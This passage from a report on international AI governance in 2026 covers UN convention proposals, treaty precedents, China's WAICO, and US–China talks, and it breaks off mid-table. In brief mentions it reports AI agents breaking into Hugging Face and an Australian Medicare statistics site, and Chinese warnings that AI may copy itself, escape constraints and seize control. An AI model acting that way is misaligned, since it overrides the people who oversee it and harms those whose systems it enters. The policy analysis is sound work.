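The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, welcomed the September appeals but thought they were too limited. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, wanted every country to "implement and enforce" its own rules. He asked for mandatory licences before companies develop or release a model, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. Countries would also bar companies from their markets if they failed basic safety requirements. This would give states without an AI industry some influence over those that have one, if their markets were large enough to matter to the companies.

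Its policy director replied to the Call in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). He called the plan for an international institution and an offer by Altman and Amodei to accept on-site inspectors "excellent first steps", but insisted on independent, binding oversight. He also wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, until researchers had made it safe. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged the same. Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration mentions recursive self-improvement, and the Declaration also omits on-site inspectors.

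Brakel also warned governments against giving the companies a "liability shield". The Paris Declaration, six weeks later, illustrates his concern. Its sentence on large-scale damage promises both to protect the people affected and to give AI companies "legal certainty". A government could satisfy it with a law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause, or with one that caps what they owe.

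The criticism about enforcement is correct, and the only real answer from supporters of declarations is that binding rules were not available. Even the Council of Europe's convention is still not in force. Declarations can deal with companies directly and sometimes lead to lasting work, such as the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit.

Nuclear safety offers a more exact precedent for incident reports. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on how states should warn one another of accidents that spread radiation across borders. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union stayed silent until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. The guidelines had failed in the first serious case, but negotiators used them as a starting text and adopted a binding convention on early notification five months after the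 accident.

The Paris signatories could do similar preparatory work on AI. They would have to agree on which incidents count as serious, who must be told and how quickly, all of which the declaration leaves open. If a worse accident changed minds in Washington and Beijing, a treaty conference could adopt these definitions, which would be much more useful to it than a statement that early warning is essential.

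## Proposals for a UN framework convention and an international AI agency

At the General Assembly in September 2026, a few governments wanted more than a declaration. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, told the Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye stressed the need for a common international legal framework for AI in his address. Erdoğan's phrase could cover almost any kind of treaty, while Balakrishnan named a particular type and described an institution that might go with it.

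### What Singapore asked for

Balakrishnan saw three sources of risk: loss of control of autonomous systems, rogue actors who use AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political, social and economic disruption. He thought it was too late for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He instead asked for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He compared such rules to traffic lights, which drivers understand the same way in New York and Beijing.

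Balakrishnan's speech was more tentative than the headlines about it. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that he asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" at the Asia Society in New York the day before. He also said that nobody, not even an AI's creator, has absolute control of the "kill switch". If he is right, pre-release tests and limits matter more than the shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Declaration.

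The three risks he describes would be difficult to cover with one set of duties. A treaty could require tests for loss of control and safeguards against help with biological weapons. A state's duties on political disruption would be much harder to define, and a government could use them to justify censorship. A framework convention would let states adopt protocols on the first two risks while they argued about the third.

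Balakrishnan cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as one precedent. Tommy Koh, a Singaporean diplomat, presided over the end of its negotiations, which ran from 1973 to 1982. The convention took another twelve years to enter into force, and the United States has never joined. Singapore also convenes the Forum of Small States. Singapore's digital minister said the forum has about 108 members in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* (Teo, 2026). That is more than half of the UN's membership, though its members do not vote as a bloc.

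Others had suggested a framework convention before. In 2025, an expert panel convened by a council of former General Assembly presidents recommended a special session on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) to consider a framework convention and a feasibility study for a UN agency. The Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* describes an open letter supporting such a session. One signatory, Paul Shrivastava, warned that once a threat becomes undeniable, little time remains to act. Singapore was the first government to raise the idea of a convention from the Assembly's podium.

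### Singapore's follow-up

Singapore's next steps focused more on institutions and incident reports than on a treaty text. On 12 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and tighten its requirements over time (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). This went further than the testing standards in Balakrishnan's speech, because an auditor would need access to models.

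On 28 October, Norway and Finland hosted a virtual meeting of leaders on frontier AI safety. Wong used it to propose an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, so that companies and countries could learn from each other's failures, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026) adds that interested countries could start the scheme among themselves. A month earlier, a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, had identified evaluation, incident reporting and communication as subjects on which countries with different regulations could still agree, according to Lee's *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026).

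The pilot is the most likely of these ideas to happen soon because it needs neither a treaty nor the consent of the United States or China. It would also be the easiest to ignore. Without American participation, it would depend largely on what companies such as OpenAI chose to report.

### The ozone treaties

The ozone agreements are the strongest precedent for starting with a framework convention. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which states adopted in March 1985, required parties to cooperate on research and exchange information. It also created a conference that could adopt protocols, but it set no limits on chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, states adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons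 (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. The protocol entered into force in January 1989, less than four years after the convention's adoption.

Several things made this speed possible. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and one American firm, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Companies could develop and sell substitutes. The United States, where most of the political pressure began, wanted a strong agreement.

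The protocol's design helped too. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to pay those countries' costs. Parties also had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which made staying out expensive. Once a chemical is listed, the parties can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the new limit binds every party without another ratification. Every member of the UN has now joined.

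### The climate treaties

The UN can produce a framework convention quickly. The General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention in December 1990, and governments adopted the text 17 months later, in May 1992. Industrial countries accepted the aim of returning their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the convention did not bind them to do so.

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding targets for industrial countries, which were to cut their emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty of this kind. The protocol could enter into force only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, it needed Russia's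 ratification to reach the emissions threshold. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005, almost thirteen years after states had adopted the convention.

In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, states gave up negotiating each other's targets. Every party must prepare a national target, report on it and renew it every five years, but it decides what the target is and has no legal duty to achieve it. The agreement entered into force in less than a year. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between the adoption of the convention and the Paris Agreement.

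The whole economy depended on fossil fuels, so every government had powerful industries and consumers to protect. Substitutes were expensive for decades. The parties to the UN climate convention have also never agreed on a voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus.

### Which precedent fits AI

AI looks more like CFCs on the supply side, because a handful of companies, mostly in two countries, train the most capable models. These companies depend on advanced chips that very few factories can make. Parties to an AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rule by withholding chips or market access from countries that do not join.

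The politics of an AI treaty look more like those of climate change than those of ozone. Governments expect AI to bring growth and military strength, and a state that holds back gives up those gains itself while its rivals share the benefit of its restraint. The United States opposes international control, as it opposed the Kyoto Protocol. A safer model could serve the same purpose as a CFC substitute only if it were about as capable and as cheap as the model it replaced, and nobody can promise that yet.

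AI also differs from both in ways that affect a treaty's design. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage whoever makes it, whereas a model's danger depends on its abilities, safeguards and users. AI also changes much faster. Even on the ozone schedule, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would double six to eleven times between a convention and the first limits taking effect, at the pace the Scientific Panel cites. Any number in an AI protocol would be out of date by then, so Montreal's procedure for tightening limits by vote may be the part most worth copying, though governments that refuse to be outvoted would resist it.

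### What existing agencies can do

Balakrishnan suggested that AI may need an institution to set common technical standards. He cited the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which have very different powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) are also worth comparing.

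| Agency | Legal basis | Powers over members | What could carry over to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Its statute, in force since 1957, and safeguards agreements with individual states | Inspects nuclear material and sites; can report breaches to the Security Council | Inspection in return for access to the technology |
| OPCW | The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Inspects private chemical plants; can inspect any site at another member's request | The same rules for every member, and protection for trade secrets |
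| ITU | Its constitution and convention of 1992, and the Radio Regulations | Coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits; has no inspectors; most technical standards are voluntary | Common formats for tests and reports, worked out with companies |
| ICAO | The Chicago Convention of 1944, in force since 1947 | Sets safety standards, from which a state may declare a difference; audits national regulators | Standards that change without a new treaty, and duties to report and investigate accidents |

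The IAEA's founding statute did not give it a general right to inspect its members. That right came mainly with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers in the treaty open only the civilian sites they choose. Inspectors compare a state's records with what they find and look for the loss of set amounts, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. In 1991 they learned that Iraq, which they had inspected regularly, had run a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites. The agency then developed an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline to sign it. The agency's safety standards for nuclear plants, the part of its work closest to what Balakrishnan asked for, are mostly advisory.

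The OPCW treats its members more equally. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban and the inspections, and in 2023 the organisation confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including new ones that are on no list. An AI treaty could use a similar clause to cover unforeseen dangerous abilities. But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, which is a surprise visit to a suspect site. After Syria joined in 2013, its forces used chemical weapons again, and the members' main response was to suspend some of its voting rights.

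Members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) negotiate the rules on radio frequencies as treaties and mostly obey them, because interference would harm their own services too. Technical standards also spread through self-interest, since equipment that follows them works everywhere. A shared format for test results might spread this way, but a limit on dangerous capabilities would not, because a company could gain by ignoring it.

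ICAO is probably the most useful model for ordinary AI safety. Its council can adopt a new standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of members object. A state that cannot comply must say so, and other states may then refuse to recognise its certificates. ICAO's auditors examine the government's regulator, which supervises the airlines. Other governments can act on the findings because they control their own airspace. When ICAO published a serious concern about Thailand's regulator in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines.

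Singapore's ministers have used the comparison with aviation themselves, and CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026) reports that Teo did so nine days before Balakrishnan's speech. A serious weakness of the comparison is that airlines need permission to land in another country, whereas a person can reach a foreign AI model over the internet, and an AI agent can reach a foreign government's website.

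Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his colleagues adapted the ICAO approach to AI in 2023. They proposed an international organisation that would certify governments whose AI regulation met common standards. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and would withhold chips from those countries. The organisation would not have to license every company, but the plan would depend on states being willing to accept trade losses to punish a large economy.

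### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Comparisons with nuclear regulation have dominated the debate since May 2023, when Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a passage from October 2023 in which China's foreign ministry declared support for UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI declined to recommend an agency.

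Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief. Ahmet Üzümcü, a Turkish diplomat, led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018, so he knows how inspections of a private industry work in practice.

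In an earlier statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders to which she belongs, Robinson compared AI with the arrival of the nuclear age in 1945. After the Seoul summit of 2024, she said that voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries were not enough, and called for binding, globally agreed rules. The Elders now want governments to work towards a global body that sets norms, which could be much weaker than a body that carries out inspections.

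The reference to infectious diseases may be as useful as the nuclear one. The World Health Organization's rules require a state to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of identifying it, whereas OpenAI took twelve weeks to warn Australia. A known weakness of the health rules is that the organisation needs a country's permission to enter and check what it has been told.

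Critics of the nuclear comparison usually begin by pointing out that uranium and plutonium are scarce and inspectors can weigh them, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy in minutes. Supporters reply that an agency could monitor the chips and data centres needed to train the largest models. In a 2023 study of what nuclear arms control could teach about AI treaties, the researcher Mauricio Baker concluded that early preparation could make verification about as manageable as it had been for nuclear inspectors. Monitoring hardware works best for large training runs. It does much less about models that have already been stolen or published, or about new methods that need fewer chips.

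A second difficulty is that private companies control AI and it has uses almost everywhere, so inspectors might demand access to much of the economy and its commercial secrets. The chemical industry raised similar fears, and the OPCW responded by inspecting only certain kinds of plant and letting owners withhold information unrelated to the chemical weapons ban. An AI agency could likewise inspect only the few developers of frontier models, but it would need to revise that limit regularly as smaller firms gain today's frontier capabilities.

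The nuclear bargain is harder to transfer to AI. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for help with civilian technology, while five powers kept their arsenals. With AI, the states that most need inspecting are those leading its development. The OPCW does inspect the great powers, but the United States and Russia had largely lost interest in chemical weapons before they agreed to destroy them, and the United States and China are still interested in AI. An agency could still attract poorer countries by offering them computing power or access to models if they followed its rules, but this would not restrain the leading states.

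Opponents also cite the IAEA's failures. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Defenders answer that inspectors had discovered North Korea's false accounts a decade before the withdrawal. They add that nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 there could be by the 1970s. The agency is only partly responsible for this, since American security guarantees also persuaded several allies not to acquire nuclear weapons. A similar success rate might not be enough for AI if a single uncontrolled system could do worldwide harm.

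A new international agency can take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, but its statute did not enter into force until 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for most of its inspections, did not do so until 1970. Starting with a provisional body can partly solve this problem, as it did in aviation. The states that met in Chicago in 1944 set up a provisional organisation that worked from 1945 until enough of them had ratified the convention in 1947. Governments could start an AI body in the same way, with incident reports and shared tests, and leave inspections to a later treaty.

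## China's cooperation organization and the positions of BRICS, African and Southeast Asian states

China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, two months before Singapore asked whether AI needed a new institution. Governments signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July. WAICO is mainly meant to help poorer countries obtain and use AI, and most of its members are in Asia and Africa. Regional bodies there have published their own positions, and they are generally more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

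### From principles to an organization

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for partners in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Initiative, a short list of principles, states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that none should form exclusive groups to hold others back or disrupt the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". This was aimed at the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier. The Initiative also calls for tests that match an AI system's level of risk, and for AI to remain under human control.

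China (2025) submitted the same text to a UN panel on science and technology two years later, so it still seems to be the basis of Chinese policy. In the opening lines, China calls some of AI's risks hard to foresee and asks states to give equal weight to development and security.

In September 2024, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a plan at the UN for AI training and technical support in developing countries. That December, China and Zambia set up a group of friendly states at the UN to promote this kind of support.

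Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the same day China published a 13-point Action Plan for global AI governance. Most of the plan deals with infrastructure, data, energy, industry and skills. One point covers safety and calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and shared information about threats and emergencies. In the plan, China also backed the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created a month later. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Li warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly".

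Xi raised the subject again in November 2025 at a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that in June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations and invited all countries to join. The signing took place ten days short of a year after Li's proposal, while the Council of Europe's convention took five years.

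### Who has joined

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on the first day. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Several sent senior politicians, including the foreign ministers of Pakistan and Laos and Kazakhstan's minister for AI, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended as a guest.

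Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, China's foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, one more than the July total. The additional member may be China itself, if the July figure left out the host, or a country that signed later.

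None of the members named in these accounts belongs to the G7 or the European Union, but WAICO's membership overlaps closely with that of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group in which China and Russia are the largest powers. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* translates a declaration on AI by the leaders of nine SCO states, all of which have joined WAICO. India, an SCO member since 2017, is not among the nine.

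The standing committee of China's parliament approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first member to ratify, less than four months after signing, while the first ratification of the Council of Europe's convention took 20 months.

WAICO has been founded but is not yet fully set up. Xi announced its founding on 17 July, but on 9 November Xinhua quoted a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as still referring to preparations and the work needed to get the organisation running.

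### What the agreement provides

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". According to Xinhua's report of 19 July, the agreement covers WAICO's functions, structure, decision-making and membership. Xinhua described the members as equals who would build the organisation through consultation, but did not list its organs or give a voting formula or budget. These details will largely determine how much influence a small member has. If China pays most of the costs, as hosts of new organisations often do, it could have great influence even with a single vote.

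Xinhua listed three main tasks:

- WAICO will give priority to building skills in developing countries through training, joint research, technical cooperation and exchanges on policy.
- It will match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and encourage them to build open-source technology together.
- It will support the UN, including the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals.

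None of these tasks concerns dangerous capabilities or involves testing frontier models, reporting incidents or admitting inspectors. Xinhua also reassured governments that membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development or affect their cooperation with others.

The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, describes the closest thing WAICO has to a safety role in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It lists "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among WAICO's objectives and the harmonisation of technical standards among its functions. Members could in principle use the standards work to agree on common safety tests, but they would have to want to, and few of them have developers whose models would need such tests.

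The agreement does not mention events like the break-in by AI agents, but Hugging Face reported that break-in on the day of the signing ceremony, too late for the drafters to have considered it. After four months of incidents, China still presented WAICO the same way in November, when Guo again named practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South as its focus.

WAICO is meant to offer poorer countries technology without safety conditions. If it does, the agency that Singapore and others have discussed would have less bargaining power if it offered those countries computing power in return for following its rules.

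### China's warnings about losing control

Chinese officials discuss more serious dangers elsewhere. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024 warned that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. But in the Security Council in September 2026, Ambassador Fu Cong called for solidarity and equal weight on development and security. This partly repeated the formula of the 2023 Initiative, so the summer's incidents had not visibly changed China's official position.

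In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

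The Chinese Communist Party controls Qiushi, so the essay's publication means at least that such a warning is acceptable at a high level, though it does not commit the government to anything. Officials who want stricter rules can cite the essay, and it weakens the argument that China regards loss of control as a Western worry.

This leaves a gap between what the party's journal prints and what China has asked 38 countries to work on. One likely reason is that China wanted members quickly, and a government with no frontier developer gains more from training courses than from rules on frontier models. China may also prefer to discuss the worst dangers with Washington directly. A less flattering explanation is that safety duties in WAICO would fall first on Chinese companies, because few other members have companies near the frontier. China has published nothing that shows which reason mattered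 most.

### What three regional groups want

BRICS, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have each set out a position on civilian AI, but none of their texts on AI is a treaty. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

| Text | What it asks of international arrangements | Main risks it names | How it ranks access and safety |
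|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS leaders' statement, July 2025 | Governance with the UN at its centre and respect for each state's own laws | Bias, disinformation, lost jobs, environmental costs and concentrated markets | Access first, with safety as one condition of fair development |
| African Union strategy, July 2024 | A stronger African voice in global rules, and help with skills and infrastructure | Bias, disinformation, lost jobs, and harm to African cultures and languages | Development first, with national safeguards |
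| ASEAN guides, 2024 and 2025 | Rules that work together across borders | Errors, deepfakes, leaks of private data, copyright infringement and bias | Safe use as a way to earn trust and spread the technology |

The BRICS leaders adopted their statement in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, twenty days before Li proposed the new organisation. They wanted the UN to lead because every country belongs to it, and they warned against fragmented efforts. They also defended each state's right to regulate AI in its own way, which would make a treaty with strict common duties hard to write. On access, they favoured open-source technology and fair competition, which countries that buy most of their AI abroad have good reason to want.

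BRICS members have since backed different initiatives. China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Iran have joined WAICO. In September 2026, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asked UN members to explore an institution with verification powers. The Rio statement is therefore a poor guide to how individual members would vote on a treaty about frontier AI.

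The African Union's Continental AI Strategy is more a development plan than a proposal for international law. Ministers endorsed it in Accra in July 2024, and it covers 2025 to 2030. It has five priorities: using AI's benefits, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment and cooperating. The Union wants its members to adopt national strategies, strengthen their data laws and adapt AI to African needs. Its concern about culture is partly practical, because a model trained on little text in Yoruba or Amharic works badly for their speakers, and a system built from foreign data may misjudge African patients or borrowers.

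African governments issued a declaration in Kigali in April 2025. They aimed for a $60 billion fund to pay for computing power, research and new companies, and planned a panel of African scientists to advise on AI's effects and risks. They proposed no comparable sum for safety testing. Such spending would be hard to justify in countries where researchers cannot get enough computing power to build a model.

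Binding agreements have been slow in Africa too. The African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it entered into force only in 2023, after 15 states had ratified it. Individual governments can move faster. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration.

ASEAN has chosen the lightest approach. Its digital ministers issued their first guide in February 2024, which is voluntary and mainly for companies. Companies are to judge how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then decide how closely a person should supervise it. For example, a system can recommend films without human approval but should not make a medical diagnosis without it. Reuters reported during the drafting that EU officials had toured Asia to promote stricter rules, and that the ASEAN draft was friendlier to business.

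The second guide, from January 2025, covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It is the regional text closest to the current debate on frontier models. In it, ASEAN recommends incident reporting, independent testing and research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Later that year, ASEAN leaders backed a regional AI safety network, an idea Malaysia had promoted. The network would be a natural place to try the reporting pilot that Singapore's prime minister proposed in October 2026. But ASEAN decides by consensus and avoids interfering in its members' affairs, so it is unlikely to create binding duties on its own.

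None of the three groups makes loss of control its central concern. Their main texts all predate the incidents of 2026, so it would be wrong to read them as a considered rejection of limits on frontier AI.

### A rival forum or a missing seat

WAICO is commonly read in two ways. The first is that China is building a rival to the forums led by the United States and its allies. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, which is sympathetic to China, contrasts an inclusive, open-source path with American export controls. The second is that China is offering developing countries a place in discussions that had gone on without them. Xi took this view at the opening conference, presenting the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

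The membership gives some support to the first reading. The organisation is based in China, all nine states behind the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's declaration have joined, and no G7 country is known to have done so. The work on standards could also help Chinese firms, because if members adopt technical standards that suit Chinese systems, those systems become cheaper to buy and harder to replace. The plan to match supply with demand also fits the first reading, since China would be by far the largest supplier.

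The WAICO agreement lets members work with anyone else, so they do not form a closed bloc. Vietnam has long-running disputes with China in the South China Sea, and Brazil does not need Chinese protection. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention the day it opened for signature and later joined WAICO. Members can accept Chinese training and also buy American chips, if the United States will sell them, and many probably intend to do both.

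*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, complains that developing countries are badly under-represented and that AI governance is fragmented. The complaint about representation is fair, since 118 countries had no part in seven earlier initiatives outside the UN. But WAICO does little to reduce fragmentation, because it is one more body with its own members and meetings.

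WAICO's 38 members are only a fifth of the UN's membership, and most developing countries have not joined. Developing countries already have a seat in the Global Dialogue, but WAICO gives its members regular access to China, one of the two countries that build the most capable AI. That access is worth having even if China sets much of the agenda.

The published tasks fit both readings, because a state can gain influence by providing something that others want. They give much less support to the claim that China has created a body to govern AI's dangers. WAICO could not check a frontier model or warn a neighbouring country about an escaped AI agent unless its founding members gave it new duties.

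## The United States' objections and its talks with China

The United States does not take part in WAICO, but it deals with China directly. On 24 September 2026, in Washington, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Two days earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. His administration accepts talks between governments, and even shared warnings, as long as no international body gains authority over American AI.

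### The American position

In his speech, Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said his government would now officially call AI "super intelligence". Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, an Associated Press report, adds that Trump compared people who fear AI with those who had warned about global warming. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, also quotes Trump's refusal to "stifle growth" of something "bigger than the industrial revolution".

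Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, made the case more calmly in the Security Council the next day and offered allies a share in the technology's benefits (Pandey, 2026, *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*). Kratsios also wrote on X that the United States was committed to diplomacy, but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

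The Trump administration objects to foreign and international authority over AI companies, but not to US government power over them. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Trump replied on social media that the existential threat was a "hoax", and in the same post he boasted of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Roytburg notes that the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

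### How the position changed after 2024

In 2024, under President Biden, the United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, signed the Council of Europe's convention and hosted the first meeting of the network of government testing institutes. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected every effort by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare records. He said much the same at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, a week after the United States had voted against the membership of the UN's Scientific Panel.

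The change in substance was smaller than this contrast suggests. The 2024 resolution was not binding, and American negotiators at the Council of Europe had wanted to let each government decide how to treat private companies. Trump's officials still accept some voluntary texts, including the New Delhi declaration. The main change is that the United States has stopped helping to build shared institutions. A future president could resume that work more easily than persuade two thirds of the Senate to approve a strict treaty.

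### Four objections and the answers to them

American officials usually run several arguments together, but the answers to them differ.

Sovereignty is the most general objection. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the United States held in 2025 that the UN is the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own policies. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that regulation stays with "sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN only provides platforms for cooperation, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* (2025). He was right about the Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can give orders. A treaty would go further, but it would bind the United States only if the Senate agreed. The better answer is that a state can also lose control when others do too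 little. Australia's laws, for example, did not stop an American company's agent from entering the country's Medicare statistics site. The objection is still strong against an agency that could tighten rules by majority vote.

The administration also fears losing its lead. *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026) reports that Trump promised to make sure the United States wins the contest for superintelligence. The concern is also commercial. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that a 2025 executive order aims at worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models, which global rules written by others could hinder. A rule that slowed American and Chinese companies equally would preserve the lead, but this depends on how well China's compliance could be verified. A lead also does not protect against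 losing control of a model, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a leading American company.

American officials also fear censorship. At the Paris summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that American AI must stay free of ideological bias and not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. Kratsios later told the Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to CSIS. The concern about censorship is reasonable, since China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a global duty to fight disinformation could help governments silence critics. A treaty could avoid this problem by regulating dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, rather than content.

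The complaint about slow bureaucracy has the most evidence. In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that AI could not bring a better future under bureaucracies and central control, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Council of Europe's convention supports his argument, since it is still not in force. But the objection about slowness applies most to writing technical limits into a treaty. Governments can set up a warning system in months. If institutions take years to build, governments also have a reason to start before an emergency.

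All four objections reflect a doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe at all. Trump's comparison with climate warnings does not settle the question, because a failed prediction about one danger is weak evidence about another. His administration has also agreed to set up an alert system for serious AI incidents, which would make little sense if it thought the danger was imaginary.

### What the two presidents agreed in September

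American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no lasting arrangement. The two sides discussed AI again when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit. Stan reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

The United States and China announced the agreement separately. The White House published a *Fact Sheet* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. China listed eight points of consensus, according to Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the points on AI.

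| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
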